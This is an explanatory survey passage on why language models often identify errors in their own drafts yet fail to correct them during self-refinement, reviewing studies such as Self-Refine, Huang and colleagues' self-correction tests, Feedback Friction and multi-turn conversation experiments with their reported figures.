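# Why language models can list their errors but often fail to fix them when refining their own work

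## How self-refinement works and where it can fail

Self-refinement is a method in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tries to improve its own output. The model writes a draft, critiques it, and then writes a revision meant to act on the critique. The method is easy to set up because it needs no extra training or second program, and it helps a good deal on some tasks. A known failure is that the model correctly identifies a fault in the draft but repeats it in the revision.

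In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of trick questions psychologists use whose obvious answers are wrong. Questions already in the test were not allowed. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the riddle of the lily pads that double in area every day until they cover a lake, reasoning that it was widely shared but "not part of CRT tests", although it is a standard item. When the model had to reflect on what had gone wrong, it mentioned the right rules but then justified the same riddle and submitted it again. Across the eight models, 484 of the 567 failed second attempts failed in the same way as the first.

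### One model, called three times

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything in its context: the instructions, the user's request and whatever text has come since. In self-refinement, the same model writes the draft, the critique and the revision in separate calls with different instructions. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, do not change between rounds, so the critique can affect the revision only as more text in the context. The faulty draft is in that context too, and no mechanism ensures that the revision follows the critique.

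The best-known form of the loop is Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still treats it as the standard example.

1. The model receives the task *x*, usually with a few worked examples, and writes a first draft *y*₀.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, with instructions to criticise, and writes feedback *f*₀. The feedback should point to something specific and propose a change.
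3. The model receives the task, the draft and the feedback, and writes *y*₁.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. Earlier drafts and critiques stay in the context, so that the next draft is *y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ), where M is the model.
5. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the critique contains a signal that the draft is good enough.

One of the original examples of self-refinement starts with a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one. The model generates a critique that the program is slow and could use the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2, then rewrites the program with that formula.

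Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but the gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, judges preferred the refined dialogue reply 74.6% of the time and the first draft 25.4%. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, they preferred the refined version in 36.2% of comparisons and the first draft in 3.8%. On mathematical word problems, GPT-4's score barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%, partly because the critiques of mathematics were mostly uninformative. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

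Self-Refine also reports a manual analysis of 70 cases, half successes and half failures, from mathematics and a task of making code faster. In 33% of the failures the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed the wrong fix. In only 6% was the critique good but badly carried out. If those proportions held generally, bad critiques would explain nearly all failures to fix errors. But 6% of 35 failures is about two cases, and the models are now several generations old. A flawed critique also doesn't always prevent a fix, since in a third of the successes the reviser corrected the draft even though the critique was partly wrong.

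The large gains should also be discounted, because a needlessly poor first draft is easy to improve. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that some of Self-Refine's prompts for the first draft were weak or wrong, with worked examples that did not match the task, while its prompts for refinement were sound.

Later models have not rescued the method on reasoning problems. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and competition mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, but it fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. The steepest of these falls came in the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 84.7% to 52.0%. Its repair rate, the share of wrong drafts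 that the round made right, was about a third. Its damage rate, the share of right drafts that the round made wrong, was about 45%, and there were far more right drafts to damage. (The exact size of such drops deserves some suspicion. Another refinement method in the same comparison took o3-mini from 86.7% to zero on this puzzle, which looks more like a scoring program unable to read the answers than like bad arithmetic.)

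### Why a critique should help at all

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) states, "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them," a claim that much later work relies on. The paper is answering the obvious objection that a model that understands a flaw well enough to describe it should not have made it in the first place. The comparison is with computational complexity theory, which separates problems whose solutions a computer can find quickly from problems whose solutions it can at least check quickly. For example, a sudoku may take an hour to solve, but the completed grid takes a minute to check.

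Self-refinement assumes that a model can check an answer more easily than it can produce one. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that, for the models of early 2024, this assumption held only for tasks where checking is exceptionally easy. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is simpler than producing the list. A model asked for a sentence containing five given words can check its answer by looking for the words. A multi-step argument is harder to check, because deciding whether step six follows requires redoing much of the reasoning. A model that redoes it may repeat the misreading that spoiled the draft. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* points out that a wrong assumption can then survive several rounds while the prose around it improves.

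This is why the source of the feedback matters. Intrinsic self-correction is self-refinement in which the model has only the task, its own draft and its own opinion of the draft. External feedback is information about the draft from another source, such as a failed software test, an error message or a document found by a search. According to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improving systems, the quality and location of this evidence determine what a revision can repair.

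Even with detailed external feedback, models can still fail to fix their errors, and success rates vary widely between models. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of how models use software tools under strict rules, a checking program gave models detailed reports of the rules they had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.6%. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models complete and correct reports on which length and wording rules a text still broke, and allowed up to eight revisions. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol met every rule in 99.8% of cases, and the small Qwen3 1.7B did so in 17.4%.

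### Four steps that can each fail

To improve its own text, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate it, correct it, and decide when to stop, and it can fail at any of these steps. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and correction separately on models' own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong and fixed 26.8% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. A model can fix more errors than it notices probably because, when asked to check its work, it solves the problem afresh and sometimes gets it right without having spotted the mistake.

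Li's detection figures come only from wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100%. A better measure compares how often a model revises its wrong answers with how often it revises its right ones. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for five models released between 2024 and early 2025, in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, the models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could to some extent tell which were wrong, but revision barely changed their accuracy. When the models guessed a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, they revised right and wrong answers about equally often, and revision made the guesses worse.

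A model that knows its answer is wrong may still not know where the error is. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model told only that its answer was incorrect fixed 16.9% of the errors. When a separate detector marked the suspect words, it fixed 19.9%, a modest gain. Hints that a model generates for itself can reduce corrections. In Li's experiment, they cut GPT-3.5's corrections from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models tested, but the third model, DeepSeek, rose from 5 corrections to 8 out of 30, too few to show much either way. The format of the reasoning may also matter. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their errors better when they write their reasoning as separate, bounded thoughts, and can then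 return to the faulty thought and continue from there.

To study correction separately from detection, researchers use oracle feedback, which means telling the model truthfully whether its answer is right without revealing the right answer. Tao and colleagues told each model either that its previous answer was correct or that it was incorrect and needed reconsidering. With this feedback, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, Mistral Large 17.1% and Llama 3.1 405B 16.8%.

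An oracle also protects good drafts. When told that their answer was right, models kept it 97% to 99.9% of the time, and for the weaker models this accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy. Ordinary users have no oracle, since someone who already knew the answer would not need the model. Kamoi and colleagues therefore class such results as unrealistic. They single out experiments that used the known answers to decide when to stop revising, which meant that the models never had to revise a correct draft.

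A model that decides for itself when to stop refining can stop too early, as ChatGPT did whenever it approved incorrect mathematics, or continue until it makes something worse. Adding more rounds doesn't solve this. Tao and colleagues ran up to five passes, and the gain in information about the right answer fell to almost nothing after the first revision.

### What a critique has to beat

The repair rates under the oracle are less impressive when compared with guessing. Each question had four options, so a model that dropped its first answer and picked at random among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. GPT-4o's rate of 33.4% is no better than chance, and two of the models scored about half what guessing would have achieved.

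A retry baseline measures how well the model does when it tries again without a critique. A second attempt will fix some errors by luck, and researchers who compare only the first and last drafts will wrongly attribute those fixes to the critique. For open-ended writing, they can't calculate the chance of a lucky fix, so they have to measure the baseline. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026), the same reviser rewrites the same draft once with a critique and once without, and the difference in score is the gain from the critique. Weatherhead and colleagues included a similar condition in their trick-question experiment. Asking only for replacements did about as well as having the model write itself instructions or keywords first, though a written explanation of the failure did slightly better.

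A stricter comparison also gives each method the same number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because the tokens used for critiques could instead produce several fresh attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) made that comparison for small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It found that no method of self-criticism was significantly better than repeated sampling, and six were significantly worse. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), however, compared refinement with and without an explicit critique and found that the critique helped in most settings, especially for the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. That model's score rose from zero to 6.67% on a 30-question competition, a gain of two correct answers, and from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 problems. Critiques can therefore provide some useful information, but for models of this size the benefit is small and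 may not justify the extra tokens.

### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five explanations for the gap between naming an error and fixing it. Several of them could be true at once.

- The list is unreliable: models cannot tell their real errors from imagined ones, a view that gained ground when Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models could not dependably correct their own reasoning unaided.
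- The model is inflexible, and keeps to its first answer even when the critique it receives is accurate.
- The model lacks awareness of its own work, so that it can write a fluent account of a rule without that account controlling what it writes next.
- A second look brings no new information, which makes a revision just another attempt by the same model with the same knowledge.
- Acting on feedback is a skill in its own right, one that ordinary training leaves undeveloped and that training aimed at revision could supply.

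## The view that models cannot tell real errors from imagined ones

On this view, the weak step in self-refinement is the critique. A model asked to list the faults in its draft will usually name some, but it may list sound passages as errors and miss the error that matters. The same model then revises the draft, and it is no better at telling which of the listed errors are real. If it acts on every item, it spoils parts of the draft that were right, but if it acts on only some, it may leave errors that it had correctly identified.

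In two examples from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 criticised a wrong answer and a correct one, and nothing in the wording of the critiques distinguishes the real error from the imagined one. In the first, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18 instead of $24. When the researchers told it to find problems with its answer, it said it had made a mistake and arrived at $24, but it objected to the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which comes from the question, and not to counting the absences twice. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at $5 for four. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. Given the same instruction, it began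 with almost the same sentence about having made a mistake, and then abandoned its correct answer.

### Self-correction with and without an oracle

Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction over one and two rounds of review and revision. They used questions from three existing tests: GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems; CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, which has questions that require facts from several documents. The models had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory. In a second condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the revisions as soon as the model had the right answer.

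| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Unaided revision lowered every score. The oracle raised every score without explaining any errors, because the model kept its right answers and retried only the wrong ones. (On CommonSenseQA, lucky guesses probably helped too.)

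On a sample of 200 math problems, GPT-4 at first got 191 right and 9 wrong. After two rounds of refinement, it had 178 right, 13 fewer. If a critic wrongly objected to only one in ten of the right solutions, it would raise about 19 false alarms and at most nine true ones. Most of the errors it reported would be imagined, even though it usually left sound work alone. The share of false alarms grows as the first drafts improve.

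GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy halved after one round. The wrong options in that test are often loosely relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushed it towards one of them. They also tried several wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, including a neutral one that asked the model to check whether its answer was correct. The size of the drop varied with the wording, by more than ten points for Llama 2, but no wording raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

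One of Self-Refine's weak first prompts was for writing a passage that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear, and the model received that requirement only through the feedback. In the original experiment, refinement raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all of the concepts, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of them in its first draft. Refining that draft took six more calls to the model and lowered coverage to 75.1%.

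### Fixing errors that someone else has found

If the critique is the weak step, a model should do much better when told where its error is. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The mistakes are plain. In one solution, PaLM 2 drops "hypochlorite" halfway through sorting four words. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases, compared with less than 25% for PaLM 2 and less than 15% for GPT-3.5.

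The models reported mistakes in flawless solutions much more often when they examined each step separately, with written reasoning, than when they answered one question about the whole solution. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every check carries some chance of a false alarm, so a model that makes enough checks will eventually report a mistake that isn't there. Asking a model to list all the faults in a long draft could well have the same effect.

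For the fixing test, the researchers used the true location of the mistake. A program kept the steps before it and had PaLM 2 rewrite the faulty step and continue from there. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this repaired 43.9% of the wrong answers, against 20.4% when the program restarted from a random step. On the other four kinds of puzzle, restarting from the true location repaired 18% to 37%, and restarting from a random step repaired 5% to 22%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports a similar pattern. Restarting from steps that really were free of error led to a correct answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from steps that still contained the mistake.

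In simulations, revision did more good than harm on most of the puzzles once the error-finder located errors correctly about 60% to 70% of the time. None of the five models reached that level overall.

This is good evidence that finding errors was a serious weakness, but weaker evidence that fixing them was easy. PaLM 2 never had to act on a critique. The program had removed the faulty step and everything after it, whereas in self-refinement the old draft stays in the model's context. Even then, the new step was often identical to the old one, and the program had to generate up to eight versions to get a different one. Most wrong answers also stayed wrong, from 56% on the shuffled objects task to 82% on arithmetic. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. It attributes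 their failures mainly to poor monitoring of their own reasoning, yet the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they were told where the error was.

Critiques are easier to study in programming, because software tests can detect the failure and the critique only has to explain it. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on programs written by Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When a program failed, a model received the error message and explained what had gone wrong, and the original model used that explanation to rewrite the program. Code Llama and GPT-3.5 repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanation than when they wrote it themselves.

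Because GPT-4 had no stronger model to help it, the researchers recruited 16 people to explain why 40 programs failed. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. On competition problems, the hardest group, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. The researchers then read all the explanations and judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. Unlike the human participants, who sometimes wrote that they were unsure, GPT-4 never expressed uncertainty, so its explanations gave no hint about which ones to distrust.

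Better critiques helped, but GPT-4 still failed in almost half of its attempts to use the human explanations, even though over 90% of those explanations seemed correct. Some may have been correct but too vague to be useful. The experiment cannot separate this effect from failures to carry out good advice.

### Judging answers and producing them

A model that judges answers better than it produces them could improve its work simply by writing several answers and choosing the best. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this on 14 models of 2024 or earlier, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4-Turbo. The tasks covered mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then read them and picked one. The researchers calculated

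*D* = *S*(chosen) − *S*(random),

where *S*(chosen) is the average score of the answers that the model picked and *S*(random) is the average score of answers drawn at random from the same sets. If *D* is positive, the model's judgement adds something to its ability to write answers.

In all but two of the comparisons, *D* was not significantly above zero. GPT-4-Turbo's choices raised its mathematics score from 93.6% to 94.3%. Llama 2 13B Chat's choices were worse than random and lowered its score from 28.3% to 22.8%. Giving Llama 2 models more worked examples of how to choose did not reliably help.

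The lack of a significant gain does not prove that there was none, and the strongest models had small positive differences on nearly every task. A model that is right 94% of the time also has little room to improve by choosing among its answers to a question, because most of them will be correct. Jiang and colleagues ran a more informative follow-up test, in which they replaced the wrong answers with cruder ones, such as numbers a hundred times too large or too small, and the models chose better. The models could reject obviously wrong answers but had trouble with errors plausible enough for them to have written, which are the errors that a self-critique has to catch.

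The cause may be partly how these models are trained. Most language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which were trained differently, gained about four to six points from choosing among their own answers to trivia and truthfulness questions. But they differ from the other models in many ways, including their training data, so these gains don't establish whether the training method is a cause.

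Models can also be too generous to their own work, so a critique can fail by praising a real fault as well as by inventing one. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study by Liangming Pan and colleagues in which all six models favoured their own output, and the bias grew with each round of refinement. The wording often became easier to read, but the substance did not improve.

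Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research published up to May 2024 and found no study that convincingly showed models correcting themselves with feedback from an ordinary prompted model, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. Self-correction did work, they found, with reliable external feedback or after training on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000. They placed the bottleneck in generating feedback, as Self-Refine had in a small analysis of its own failures. They also wrote that earlier studies widely agreed that models can refine their answers when the feedback is reliable. This now looks too optimistic, since some later models have failed to act on complete and correct reports of their errors.

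### Results from newer models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models of 2024 or earlier, and the general drop in accuracy that Huang and colleagues found has not persisted. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had newer models revise their answers unaided and mostly found gains. The largest gains were on Boolean satisfiability problems, where the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. These problems can be very hard to solve, but their answers are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on them rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones.

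The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gained much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where its score rose from 11% to 13.5%. It changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, and came out ahead only because it had so many wrong answers to change. Apparently it could tell good answers from bad when checking was easy, but hardly at all on the expert questions.

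Stav and colleagues found the same tendency within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Revision helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65), although the checkability ratings came from two other language models. The study also has no retry baseline, so some of the improvement may be due to luck.

Finding errors in long pieces of work is still hard for much stronger models. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected records of AI agents carrying out software and computer tasks, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to find that mistake. The best results were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer tasks. Deciding only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model tended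 either to report failures in successful runs or to miss real ones. These records average about 30 steps and come from other systems, so the figures may not apply to a model reviewing its own short answer.

Having the correct answer does not necessarily enable a model to locate an error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when given a correct solution to compare it with.

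### Correction without detection

If poor detection explains why models leave errors in place, models that notice more of their errors should also fix more of them. Li's experiment on 346 wrong solutions found no such pattern. Claude 3 Haiku noticed the smallest share of its errors but fixed the largest share, and at least 28 of its 43 corrections were to solutions it had not recognised as wrong. GPT-3.5 failed to fix at least 92 of the 137 solutions it had called wrong.

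Li also reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems and fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and fixed 26.8%. Li suggests this is because stronger models make "deeper" errors. They avoid most arithmetic slips, so their remaining errors tend to be misreadings of the problem or faulty logic, which rechecking the steps is less likely to expose. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

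The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek made so few errors that the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, a doubtful method when one of them noticed only a tenth of its mistakes. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026.

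Three models cannot show that detection and correction are unrelated in general. A better test would check whether the errors each model noticed were the ones it fixed, but Li reports only totals. The results also don't address false alarms, which caused much of the harm in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The counts do show that a model can fix errors it did not report and can fail to fix errors it reported.

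Other research supports the first half of that claim. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When the researchers inserted mistakes into this working, the models could still reach the right answer without mentioning that anything was wrong. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to this silent correction, and could adjust it to control how well the models detected errors.

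*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) identifies an internal confidence signal separate from the probabilities a model assigns to its words. The signal predicted which errors the model could correct, while measures of the model's outward behaviour did not. A model may therefore have information about its errors that never appears in its written critique, so a model that lists faults badly may still be able to tell real errors from imagined ones.

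## The view that models are inflexible and keep their first answer

On this view, a revision can fail even when the critique is accurate, because the model returns to its first answer. GPT-4 may have done this when it failed to repair programs with the help of human explanations, but it is unclear how usable those explanations were. A better test would give the model the best possible feedback and many chances to act on it, then check whether it keeps giving the same answer.

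### Ten rounds of informed feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, built such a test from two models. The first, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the second, the feedback generator, receives the question, the correct answer, a full worked solution where one exists, and all the solver's attempts so far. It explains what went wrong without revealing the answer. The solver then receives all its earlier attempts, with the feedback on each, and tries again. This repeats for up to ten rounds and stops once the solver answers correctly, so accuracy cannot fall from one round to the next.

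In one example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and loses 2 more on Wednesday. The solver correctly works out that he has 35 left after Tuesday, but then subtracts 2 from 58 and answers 56. After feedback that the second subtraction should start from 35, the solver corrects its answer to 33.

The researchers compared three grades of feedback. The simplest indicated only that the solver's answer was wrong. For the second, the solver wrote its own feedback after being given the correct answer and any worked solution, which a model refining its own work never has. For the third and strongest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback from the same information. A program then masked the answer wherever it appeared. It hid the letter of the right option in multiple-choice questions and every accepted form of the name in trivia questions. In ordinary multiplication, it also hid the intermediate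 products, because the solver could get the answer just by adding them.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They worked on nine tasks:

- two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 (a competition for strong school students) and MATH-500
- two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA
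- three multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU Pro, which cover many subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions
- five-digit multiplication, in ordinary numbers and in base 16.

Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's accuracy with a target, the score an ideal model would get by acting on all the feedback it received. The target can be below 100% because GPT-4.1 mini sometimes gave faulty feedback. It is in effect the share of questions that the solver either got right or missed despite sound feedback. If a solver answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, missed 15 with sound feedback and missed 5 with faulty feedback, its target would be 95%.

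### How far the models fell short

With the strongest feedback, accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. AIME has only 30 questions, so the gap there is roughly five to seven questions. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got above 20% on the base-16 version.

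The models improved with feedback, and better feedback helped them more. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with the strongest feedback, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. "Inflexible" is therefore too strong for the overall pattern, because the models used much of the feedback before they stopped improving.

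To find out why some questions remained unsolved, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini read the full record of each failure by the two Claude solvers. It attributed each failure to resistance (the solver did not follow sound feedback), poor feedback, or something else. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, resistance accounted for 62.8% of the remaining errors on MMLU Pro, 71.7% on TriviaQA, 85.7% on GPQA and 100% on AIME. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. The GPQA and AIME percentages are based on very few questions, however, and the GPQA figure is probably six out of seven.

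The solvers' behaviour on multiple-choice questions is stronger evidence. They often kept choosing the same one or two options, round after round, although the prompt listed their failed attempts. A solver that crossed off each rejected option would answer any four-option question correctly by its fourth attempt.

### Possible causes of the repetition

More randomness made the two Llama 4 models' answers more varied, but few of the new answers were right, and accuracy barely improved. Jiang and colleagues tested this by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They started at zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and increased it by 0.15 each round.

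They then had the solver write 25 answers in each round, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. This helped more, on both multiple-choice and open questions, although performance on every task still fell short of its target. On multiple-choice questions, part of the gain is automatic, since each discarded option leaves fewer wrong ones to pick.

The researchers also tested whether models keep their first answers on subjects that came up often in training. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how familiar Llama 3.3 was with the subjects in PopQA, and found no consistent link with its accuracy after feedback. Longer problems did not produce more resistance to feedback either. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although its starting score was lower on the six-digit problems. The three Llama models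 also tended to fail on different questions. Of the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one model got wrong, only one was missed by all three.

The findings on confidence changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from June 2025, Jiang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the solver assigned to the tokens of its first answer. This average predicted whether the first answer was right, but not how much the solver would improve. It is a poor measure of confidence in the answer itself because it mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. A solver that answers "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half can give a high probability to nearly every word in either answer. On GPQA, the averages ranged only from about 0.91 to 0.99.

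The later version, from September 2025, adds semantic entropy, a measure that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues had described in *Nature* in 2024. The model answers the same question many times, and the researchers group together the answers that mean the same thing, so that "0.25" and "one quarter" count as one answer. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

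Suppose a model answers a question 50 times. If all 50 answers agree, the entropy *H* is 0. If 45 answers are 1/4 and 5 are 1/2, *H* is about 0.33. If four different answers appear 20, 15, 10 and 5 times, *H* is about 1.28. Low entropy means the model keeps giving the same answer, even if its wording changes.

Jiang and colleagues calculated entropy for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout on five tasks. Feedback raised accuracy by about 40 to 80 percentage points where entropy was high, but hardly improved it where entropy was low. They concluded that models resist correction most when they are confident.

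The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers drew the 50 answers after the solver had read the feedback. If all 50 still give the same wrong answer, the feedback has already failed, so low entropy partly measures the same resistance it is supposed to predict. Measuring entropy before the solver reads the feedback would be a fairer test. The low-entropy groups also seem to include questions that the solver had right from the start, which left no room for improvement.

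The researchers also asked solvers whether they understood the feedback and whether they had changed their view of the problem. The solvers said yes more than 95% of the time to both questions. In one case, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It assumed the points closer to the centre form a rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The feedback explained that the boundary of this region generally slants because it follows the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the centre to the corners. Scout said its understanding had changed and correctly restated the point about the bisectors. It then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

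The right answer is 1/2. If the rectangle is cut into four equal quarters that meet at the centre, then in each quarter the centre and the nearest corner of the rectangle are at opposite ends of a diagonal, so by symmetry half of the points are closer to the centre. (The gap between what Scout said and what it did next is the main concern of the view that models lack awareness of their own work.)

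### The influence of earlier text

By the last round of this experiment, the solver's prompt could contain ten wrong answers, which may have made another wrong answer more likely. If so, some of the apparent inflexibility comes from keeping earlier answers in the prompt, which self-refinement also does.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied how earlier text affects a model when the user never says that anything is wrong. They split complete instructions into pieces. For example, one instruction was to work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts over several messages. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower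 than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

When the models received all the pieces in one message, as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so lost information does not explain the drop. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between these and the worst runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from run to run. They tended to offer a full solution before they had all the facts, and then relied too heavily on it when new facts arrived.

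A follow-up test on four tasks brings out the effect of the earlier conversation.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per message, with everything so far repeated each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per message, then a final message with everything | 76.6% | 66.5% |

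In the last condition, the final message contained all the information from the single-message condition, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The main difference between the two conditions was the earlier conversation, which included the models' own premature answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are able to do the task, and that the underlying problem is that they misunderstand what the user wants. This could well explain the premature answers, but it is a less convincing explanation of the gap that remains after the user has restated everything. Training can reduce the problem, whatever its cause. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer equally well in single-message and multi-turn formats,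 which brought them to 92–100% of their single-message performance.

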